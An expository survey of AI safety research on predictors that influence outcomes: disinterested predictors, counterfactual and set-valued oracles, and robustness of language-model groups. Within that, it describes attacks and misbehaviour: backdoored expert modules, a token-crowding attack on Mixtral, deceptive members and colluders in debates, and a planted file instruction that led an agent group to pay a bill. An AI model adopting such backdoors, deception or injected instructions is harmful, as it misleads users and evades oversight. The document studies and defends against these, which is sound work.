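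Developers usually train one network, not a weighted collection of hypotheses. Evan Hubinger therefore argued that most of the danger comes from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that larger ones may be even more alike. They might all make the same false prediction, and then the program would not ask for help. Cohen prefers to build AI from learning algorithms with proven error bounds, which ordinary neural networks lack.

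## Training predictors without a stake in the outcome

A system can request help only when some part of it disagrees with the rest, and a single trained network may have no such part. Another approach is to train the network so that it never develops a stake in the outcome. Rewarding only accuracy does not guarantee this, because a predictor can also become more accurate by making events easier to predict.

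### How training creates a stake

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company has a machine that only minimises prediction error. An intern points out that the machine's answers will shape events, so several different answers to one question might each come true, and the machine will have to output one. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves each output towards what actually happened, and never searches for predictions that would make themselves come true. By the end, a cluster of connections inside the network has begun to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps the cluster because its information reduces prediction error by more than the errors it introduces for its own purposes increase it.

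Selection by score can have a similar effect without any such cluster, as in the earlier example of publishers who ended up with the models that calmed depositors. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* gives a human parallel. States made their populations easier to predict by introducing permanent surnames, partly because they found it hard to tax and conscript people whose names kept changing.

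Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) reported the first experiments on this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the training method does not lead the learner to it. They asked whether changing the training method, but not the measure of performance, could reveal a hidden incentive.

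In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Overstating the second number by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the expected error in the next. Overstating therefore benefits the learner if that variance is above 0.25 and something in the training process takes the later round into account.

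Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and learners trained this way almost never used the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The error measure did not change, but in large populations the learners often began to overstate the second number. The outer loop compared learners after their predictions had taken effect, so it favoured those that had made their own task easier.

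A second test used a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The learner was meant to consider only the current round and therefore defect. Ordinary training again mostly produced this behaviour, while the outer loop often did not.

Q-learning failed this test even without an outer loop. It estimates the average reward of each action, and in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its rewards came from cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, or defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation therefore included the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round. Removing every outer loop can still leave a learner that behaves as if it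 were optimizing for future reward.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment more predictable, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the outer loop. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. In the second test, however, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and a selection step followed every round.

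Swapping did not work well in a third, more realistic simulation. A recommender predicted which news articles users would click on. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The simulation guaranteed that every recommender would change its audience. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop also changed their users more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training.

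These experiments from 2020 used very small models. They show that selection can reveal such an incentive, but they are poor evidence about how often this happens in today's large networks.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on answers that nobody sees before the outcome is known. Before each question, a random device decides whether the answer will be shown or hidden. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle receives no score. Occasionally the answer is hidden, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. Scored answers cannot affect the event, so under a proper scoring rule the oracle maximizes its expected score by answering honestly.

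The oracle then predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% when the newspaper publishes no forecast. A counterfactual oracle reports 30%, but under the response curve from the earlier example, publishing that figure lowers the chance to 24.6%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who reads the answer knows that its premise is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer does not describe their actual situation.

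A warning may need to describe what would happen if nobody acted on it. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The actual number was far lower, partly because the forecast helped set off the international response. A government deciding whether to act needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. But the start-up founder in Heitzig's main example wants to know how the company will do once the investors have read the forecast, which a counterfactual oracle does not predict.

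Hiding answers also has drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only that 1% of its questions, and people have to do without those answers, however urgently they need them.

The protection also covers only one question at a time. Suppose an oracle's published forecasts gradually calm depositors, making later bank runs rarer and easier to predict. Its score on later hidden answers then improves. If developers compare several oracles over a year, each in its own town, they will tend to keep the ones that had this effect, as the outer loop did in the experiments. To prevent this, they would have to choose questions whose answers can't affect one another's outcomes, or stop selecting oracles by their long-run scores.

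### Cutting the feedback from deployment

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor without using any outcome that its own answers could have influenced, and calls such a predictor *disinterested*. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a dataset that stays fixed during training. The training objective measures how far the predictor is from this target and reaches zero only if the two agree on every question.

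Some records in the dataset state facts, such as measurements and proofs. Most state only that a certain person or organisation made a claim at a certain time, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should make the predictor less likely to simply imitate what people write and so reproduce their goals and deceptions.

Their central rule is that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. The rule covers the choice among *checkpoints*, the versions of a network that developers save during training. Suppose a newspaper publishes forecasts from ten checkpoints in ten towns for a month and keeps the checkpoint with the smallest error. This breaks the rule, because that checkpoint's forecasts may have reduced its error by calming the town's depositors. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest error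 on the fixed dataset is allowed.

A disinterested predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published answer as an outside intervention, like a change in interest rates, and training does not adjust the predictor based on how that answer changes the outcome. So it might estimate that publishing a 75% forecast would cause a bank run, but training never rewarded it for causing one.

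The rule also excludes training on people's approval of the answers, which can distort probabilities even when predictions don't affect the world. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a model's estimates of a hazard were initially off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Training on comparisons between pairs of descriptions then made it overstate the hazard in some settings, because a preference for one description over another does not show how often either outcome occurs.

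Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically. Training is *consequence-invariant* if it treats every predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance of going up equals whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Any probability announced in this range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number by choosing which one to announce.

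Swapping "up" and "down" leaves the prior unchanged in this example. A predictor that respects this symmetry can't drive the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to drive it equally hard towards −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still hold the number near zero. The mirror symmetry alone also permits a predictor that gives "up" a 75% chance when the number is above zero and a 25% chance when it is below. This pushes the number away from zero in both directions and makes each step easier to predict than a coin toss. A predictor can therefore favour predictable outcomes while respecting the mirror symmetry, and the definition may not rule this out unless other symmetries do.

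Bengio and colleagues concede that the definition is also hard to check from outside, and they leave its exact relationship to the plain rule about rewards to future work. Their paper sets out requirements for a design but reports no trained system, and it lacks finished methods for steps such as turning raw text into the two kinds of record. They intend the predictor to be trained from scratch rather than built from an existing language model.

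### The bound on dangerous predictors

A training process that never rewards harm could still produce a harmful predictor by chance. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns this risk. They surround the predictor with ordinary program code, the *scaffold*, which decides what to release. The scaffold includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering.

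The theorem states that at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among those that random initialisation can produce, before any training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

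The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its initial value, and so at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it has the same limit. The theorem assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists and that training can't reach predictors that had no chance of occurring at initialisation. It does not establish that $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, and if their product is above 1, the bound rules nothing out.

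The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them occurring would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

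But errors in one network are rarely independent. If one network in 10,000 in some band treats a soothing tone as proof that a reply is safe, and this single fault causes all 10,000 errors, then $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues present their figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. They also warn that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

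The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on the rule against rewarding consequences. Without such a reward, nothing in training directly selects for the dangerous predictors in a band. Training might still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a network learn quickly also tends to make it dangerous. Nobody can calculate $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ yet. Bengio and colleagues suggest trying to refute a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by searching for dangerous predictors within a band, but a failed search would not confirm the value.

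Two further assumptions concern the ideal predictor, which matches the posterior exactly. The first is that its guarded answers are safe together, which does not follow from each answer being safe on its own. If a thousand answers each raised the log odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

The theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, so it also assumes that those probabilities reflect the real danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions, and the argument about malign hypotheses targets priors of this kind. They reply that a posterior that gave significant probability to a hidden malicious agent would also give significant probability to the agent doing harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This works for a hypothesis that describes the agent's plans truthfully.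 But if a malign hypothesis held most of the weight and falsely predicted no harm, the posterior probability of harm would be low, and the resulting predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. It also covers only one predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave several interacting predictors to future work.

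### When several answers would come true

A predictor without a stake has no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling answer to another, so something else has to choose which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, whose criteria must be explicit and open to audit. One criterion they recommend is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank run, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, the scaffold would publish 10%. If no answer would come true, it can publish the one that comes closest.

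This choice is easy because almost everybody wants to avoid a bank run. Heitzig gives a harder example, in which a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed and investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10% makes the chance of success 10%, and announcing 90% makes it 90%. Announcing 80% is also self-fulfilling but unstable, since a slightly different number would send later forecasts towards 10% or 90%. If the scaffold counts a failed company as a harm, it announces 90%. People then invest because of a number chosen for its encouraging effect, though an auditor can at least read the rule and object to it.

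Heitzig regards any rule for picking among such answers as discretion that a capable system might learn to exploit. The proposed alternative is an oracle that announces a set of probabilities. Let $f(C)$ be the start-up's chance of success after the oracle announces the set $C$. Heitzig requires that

$$C=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\},$$

where $C'$ stands for any selection from $C$, including all of it and none of it. A reader may narrow the answer down and act on the narrower version, and the result will still be one of the announced values. In the other direction, the set contains no value that could not come about in this way.

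The oracle announces the smallest set that meets this condition, its *least fixed point*. Suppose the start-up has a 40% chance if the oracle says nothing. Heitzig's method builds the set from there:

1. Start with 40%, the result of no answer.
2. Work out what would happen if the oracle announced 40%. The chance would be 31%, so add 31%.
3. Do the same for every answer that these two numbers allow. Announcing 31% alone leads to 23%, and announcing "31% or 40%" leads to 27%, so add both.
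4. Repeat with the larger set, and include any values that the results approach without reaching.

A larger set allows at least as many selections, so each round can only add values. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees a smallest solution, even if reactions change abruptly with the forecast. For example, suppose as before that an event is certain after any forecast up to 50% and impossible after any higher one. No single forecast can be correct, but "0% or 100%" is a valid set if the event is also either certain or impossible in two other cases, when that set is the answer and when no answer is given.

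For the start-up, the least fixed point contains every value from 10% to about 26% and some separate values up to 40%. If the oracle may announce only unbroken ranges, the answer is 10% to 40%. Neither version includes 80% or 90%, because a process that starts from 40% falls to 10% and never reaches them. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every self-fulfilling number from the start, which gives 10% to 90%.

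The choice between these rules affects the founder. In Heitzig's model, the founder and investors react to the midpoint $m$ of the announced range and its width $w$:

$$f(C)=(1-0.6\,w)\,g(m)+0.6\,w\,b,$$

where $g(m)$ is the chance after a single forecast of $m$, and $b$ is the 40% chance after no answer. The wider the range, the closer the result stays to 40%.

| Announcement | Resulting chance of success |
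|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 10% to 40% (least fixed point) | 22% |
| 10% to 90% (all self-fulfilling numbers included) | 41% |

The oracle has no discretion under either rule, but the designer's choice of rule nearly doubles or halves the start-up's chances. Heitzig calls this choice a real modelling decision and leaves open which rule is better.

The method also depends heavily on the estimate of what happens without an answer. Under the rule for unbroken ranges, an estimate of 79% gives an answer of 10% to 79%, while an estimate of 81% gives 81% to 90%. If these estimates are right, the resulting chances are about 54% and 86%. A predictor with a hidden preference could shift the answer a long way by misstating this estimate by two percentage points. Choosing by predicted harm has a similar weakness because it relies on the predictor's estimates of harm. Both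 approaches take the final choice away from the predictor, but they work as intended only if its estimates are honest.

Those estimates are also hard to learn. The method requires predicting how people would react to many possible answers, but only the answer the oracle gives produces an outcome to learn from, which Heitzig lists as an open problem. Heitzig suggests that Bengio and colleagues use the rule to break ties in their scaffold without discretion, but notes that the rule produces a set and the scaffold publishes a single output.

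### Retraining

Developers usually train a predictor more than once. The rule proposed by Bengio and colleagues allows the consequences of deployed answers to enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary observations. Each training run then uses a fixed dataset and does not reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, but the first predictor has influenced some of the data used in the second run.

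Retraining of this kind can influence events even if nobody selects predictors by their results. When the newspaper model refitted its forecasts to past outcomes, for example, they drifted towards 10% or 90%. A developer could avoid some of this by recording which forecasts people had read before each outcome, so that the next predictor can estimate the forecasts' effect instead of attributing it to other causes.

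*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a related loop in which a model's outputs change what users like, users' preferences determine which outputs people keep, and developers train the next model on the kept outputs. Earlier work it cites found that repeatedly training models on their own outputs makes them gradually lose rare cases, and that noisy or manipulated selection can make their outputs diverge from what users really prefer.

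Selection between training runs is a greater danger. Suppose several companies sell predictors that follow the rule perfectly, and customers move to the ones with the best published records. Companies then base their next models on the designs that sold best. The market works like the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues, and some predictors may have got their good records by making events more predictable. Suppose half of the designs did this, and they all scored higher than the rest. If copies of the best designs replaced the worst-scoring fifth each round, all of the designs would make events more predictable after three rounds.

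A ban on choosing checkpoints by deployed results doesn't stop customers from choosing forecasters by those results after training has ended. Extending the ban to customers would be hard, since a good record in real use is the usual reason to trust a forecaster. Customers could give more weight to records on events that the forecasts couldn't have influenced, such as the weather or questions whose answers stayed sealed.

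### Goals that training did not reward

The strategic cluster in Demski's story raises a different doubt, because it survives by being useful, not because anyone rewarded its aims. To predict people, a network needs a way to work out what a person with a given goal would do. Training might produce a part that does this planning and also applies it to the network's own outputs. Researchers call such a part an *inner optimiser*.

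Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound holds wherever a dangerous pattern comes from. An inner optimiser can do harm only by making the predictor's answers depart from the posterior on many safety-critical questions. These departures increase the training loss, and among networks with equal loss, those that make exactly the harmful departures should be rare.

The reply is weakest on the main difference between an inner optimiser and random error, which is that an optimiser's mistakes would be coordinated. Ten thousand independent mistakes would almost never form a harmful plan, but one planning mechanism could produce all of them, and the network may already need most of that mechanism to predict people well. If better predictors are more likely to contain such a mechanism, training for accuracy raises the share of predictors that are dangerous, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ may be large. Bengio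 and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing networks with the same loss and testing whether information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its corrections, identifies the dangerous ones. A reliable signal of this kind would count against their argument.

Bengio and colleagues also want the predictor to put its reasoning into words. For difficult questions, a second trained component proposes intermediate statements, the predictor assigns each a probability, and the final answer is calculated from these probabilities. A hidden plan would then have to appear in the statements or make the probabilities inconsistent, and the training objective penalises inconsistency. But the network may hold information that it never expresses in language, and the researchers acknowledge that their design only partly solves this problem.

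## Expert modules and groups of language models

The idea that part of a trained network might form a hidden plan is still a conjecture. Researchers have measured simpler things, such as how networks divide weight among their modules and how one deceptive member affects a group of language models. In the group experiments, researchers instructed or retrained the member to deceive, so the results measure how much damage a deceptive member can do, but not how often one arises on its own.

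### How a module gains weight

Large language models often contain mixture-of-experts layers, which process text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. A gate computes a score for every expert from the list of numbers that represents the token.
2. The layer keeps the $k$ highest scores and ignores the other experts.
3. It raises $e$ to the power of each remaining score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one.
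4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

If four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and $k$ is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The third gets a weight of zero, although it scored only half a point less than the second. The design saves computation. The open model Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

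The gate learns its scores in training. Let $g_i$ be expert $i$'s weight, $e_i$ its result and $y$ the layer's output. One step of ordinary gradient training changes the expert's score by

$$\Delta s_i = -\eta\, g_i\, \nabla_y L\cdot(e_i-y),$$

where $L$ is the loss of the whole network, $\nabla_y L$ is the direction of change in $y$ that would raise it fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The score rises if moving the output towards this expert's result would lower the loss. In this sense modules do compete for weight, and the formula resembles the Weighted-Score Update, which also multiplies a component's share by its performance relative to the average.

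The update to the expert's own parameters is also proportional to $g_i$, so an expert with zero weight learns nothing from the token. If the gate often picks an expert, that expert gets more training and improves, which makes the gate more likely to pick it again. Developers counter this feedback loop by adding a term to the loss that grows when a few experts receive most of the tokens. This term shifts weight towards rarely used experts regardless of how accurate they are.

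But training adjusts an expert's parameters only to lower the loss of the whole network, never to increase the expert's weight, so an expert can't gain by shading its reports. Suppose two experts with equal weight must predict an event that has a 70% chance, and they output 90% and 50%. Their average is 70%, so training changes neither. If each received its own Brier score, both would move to 70%. In a language model, the experts usually output long lists of numbers for later layers, which can't be scored as forecasts. A module might acquire something like a stake if developers removed rarely chosen experts, since that would select for modules that receive more tokens, but this too is conjecture.

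Experts can also lose influence for reasons unrelated to their performance. Many systems limit how many tokens an expert may process at once, and process several users' texts together. Once an expert is full, the system drops further tokens or sends them elsewhere. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) gives the limit as $CkN/n$ for a batch of $N$ tokens and $n$ experts, where each token goes to $k$ experts and $C=1$ leaves just enough room if the load is perfectly even. Hayes and colleagues added such a limit to Mixtral and chose seven of the eight texts in a batch so that they crowded out a token of the eighth. This changed the model's most likely answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. The attack failed when $C$ was 2 or more, or when the order of the texts was random, and it does not work on unmodified Mixtral, which has no limit.

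More recent studies alter the experts themselves. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) retrains a few experts in mixture-of-experts language models to carry hidden behaviour. Inputs with a certain marker go only to those experts, and all other inputs use the full set as before. *BadMoE* (2025) examines the same danger in experts that a task hardly uses. In both cases, the stake belongs to whoever altered the experts. Like a malign hypothesis, the altered network can behave well until a chosen moment, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor test.

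### One deceptive member

A company can also combine whole language models, each of which writes an answer that the others can read. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a group of seven models. Three answer first, three more read those answers and write their own, and the last turns the second set of answers into one response.

The reading test used 500 hard questions with four options each. The final model couldn't see the text and relied on arguments from the other six models, which were given the right answer. In the most vulnerable version, each of those six saw only part of the text. The group reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for the final model alone. One deceptive model in the second layer, which argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, lowered the group's accuracy to 44.3%. Leaving out that model's argument would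 have raised accuracy by about 45 points, even though the group would have lost the part of the text that model saw.

One deceiver did less harm when every model saw the whole text and a stronger model answered, lowering accuracy from 97% to 88%. On open-ended questions, a single deceiver reduced the group's win rate against a reference model from 49.2% to 37.9%, which is about what the final model achieves alone.

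The best defence in the reading test converts the second-layer arguments into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This restored accuracy to 82%, while running the final model on every subset of the arguments and taking a vote reached only 61%. On the open-ended questions, discarding the smaller cluster recovered all of the lost performance.

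Clustering has the same weakness as the median, since it removes whatever is unusual. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist may be the outlier because it saw information the others did not. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each model solve the problem itself before scoring the others' answers, and that it ignore their stated confidence. This protects an honest outlier only if the other models can check its answer.

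In a debate, the models revise their answers after reading one another's. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran three-member debates on hard mathematics problems. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B ended with 42% of their answers correct. Replacing one copy with an honest model of a different kind raised this to 71%. When the replacement was deceptive, the two remaining copies got only 22% correct. By these figures, replacing a copy with an unknown model improves accuracy on average if the chance that the new model is deceptive is below about 59%. However, the 71% includes the new model's own answers, so some of the gain may come from that model being better at mathematics.

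Making one of the honest members a different model also helped when one of the three members was already deceptive. When the honest members were copies of the same model, at least one of them ended up wrong on 31% of the problems they had all solved at the start, compared with 6% when one of them was a different model.

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five debaters and a coordinating model that reads the final answers and decides. The table shows the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones, with GPT-4o in every role.

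| Deceptive members | All push one wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

A single deceiver has nobody to collude with, so the gap in the first row suggests that these figures are noisy. With three colluders, a majority vote would have gone wrong every time, but the coordinating model compared the evidence and often sided with the honest minority. Newer models did even better against three colluders: the share was 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% (two questions out of 61) for GPT-6 Astra.

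Relying on a coordinator's judgement makes the coordinator the weak point. When Liu and colleagues compromised it, every answer came out wrong. Debate also spread unauthorised actions. In one case, the task was to update an address, but an instruction planted in a file led to a bill. A single model read the bill but did not pay it. In a group of five, two members at first recommended paying, the other three agreed during the debate, and the system sent the money, although no member had a stake in the payment.

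Markets also limit deceivers by letting them lose money. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Llama model either debated or traded on questions with two possible answers. Traders kept their winnings from one question to the next. With one malicious member, debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%. With nine, debate fell to 44% and the market only to 60%. A single honest copy working alone was right 70% of the time, so the market was never worth the extra computation.

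### Errors that move together

The ten honest copies did so poorly as a market because they made the same mistakes. If $N$ forecasts have errors of equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. However large $N$ becomes, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies and about 0.40 between models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.59 between different small models that estimated unknown quantities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

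| Group | Correlation | Members | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | 0.70 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Small models from different families | 0.40 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Small models estimating quantities | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |

The last row probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which includes the event's uncertainty. Two forecasters who both say 50% before every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither has made a mistake. Still, the human crowd's Brier loss on the same questions was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161, so the models made many avoidable errors.

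Multiple-choice tests don't have this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

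Even an accurate table of pairwise error correlations can mislead a designer, because it doesn't determine how often a majority vote fails. Suppose each of three models is wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether either of the others is, taken alone. Every pairwise correlation is then zero. If either exactly one model or all three are wrong, with the four possible patterns equally likely, the vote fails 25% of the time. If either exactly two or none are wrong, again with four equally likely patterns, it fails 75% of the time.

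*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model in a group fails on the same question. Neither a vote nor a program that chooses one model's answer can get those questions right. In a group of 67 models, all failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted, though this estimate rests on only 17 problems. On a mix of easier tests with 15 models, the best model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have been right 96.7% of the time. None of the four choosers that Chen trained or prompted closed more than about a tenth of that gap.

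Choosing models from different companies is a weak remedy for correlated errors. In Chen's easier tests, the correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reported a lower correlation within families (0.48) than between them (0.60), though the within-family and between-family pairs also differed in model size.

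One cause of the similarity is a late stage of training called preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. The correlation among copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so skipping the stage would make its copies less correlated but also less accurate.

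A designer can at least avoid counting near-copies of a model as independent sources. *Hidden Clones* (2026) lets each family of models vote internally and then gives each family one vote. This helps if families differ in size, each family is right more often than not, and errors are more alike within families than between them. The committee study instead changes the number of votes needed for a decision. Thresholds that allowed for correlated errors reduced the loss from mistakes by about 16% compared with a simple majority, but by only 2% in committees of copies.

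### Models that judge one another

An aggregator can't track accuracy when nobody knows the right answers, so developers often ask language models to grade answers instead. If the grades determine weights, a model that favours its own answers takes weight from the others. *Play Favorites* (2025) defines self-bias as giving one's own answers higher scores than equally good answers from other models. The definition specifies "equally good" answers because a strong model may be right to rate its own answers highly.

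The bias varies greatly. *UDA* (2025) reports that the gap between models' ratings of their own answers and other judges' ratings ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models underrate themselves. Hiding the models' names does not solve the problem. *UDA* cites earlier work in which large models favoured their own anonymous answers, and did so less when real names were shown. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looks for causes in the style of the answers and in the data used for later stages of training.

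A language model acting as a judge can overrate related models without any preference for them, because it marks the errors they share as correct. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and grades another model, which is right 60% of the time, by comparing that model's answers with its own. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge estimates the other model's accuracy at 55% + 9% = 64%. If the other model is closely related and gives the same wrong answer in 97% of those cases, the estimate rises to almost 70%. Kim and colleagues found that real judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers they marked as wrong.

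Suppose five equally accurate models, three of them from one family, grade one another. Each gives 70% to its relatives and 64% to the rest, so the family members average 67% and the two outsiders average 64%. If weights are proportional to grades, the family's share of the total weight is 61%, only slightly above the 60% it would have under equal weights, but if the aggregator follows the model with the best grade, it always follows a family member. Adding more judges does not help much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

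Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace grading with *peer prediction*, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of answer $A_t$ from one participant before and after reading answer $A_s$ from another. The author of $A_s$ receives

$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t).$$

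If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, its author receives a reward of 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the reward is −0.92. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. If their prior beliefs differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the groups of participants and experts are large and representative.

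The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to assess. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores computed with a 135-million-parameter expert, which recovered most of the lost accuracy.

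The theorems do not cover collusion. They also define a model's honest answer as whatever it believes, so a model can score well by reporting a mistake that most of the others share, because that mistake helps predict their answers. Peer prediction can expose dishonest answers when the models have separate knowledge, but it cannot make up for a lack of separate knowledge.

### Rewards for honest forecasts

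Forecasting questions eventually have answers, so developers can apply proper scoring rules directly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model separately with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward. In theory, all five favour the same honest forecasts, but the trained models differed. Training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score produced the best logarithmic score and the best match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

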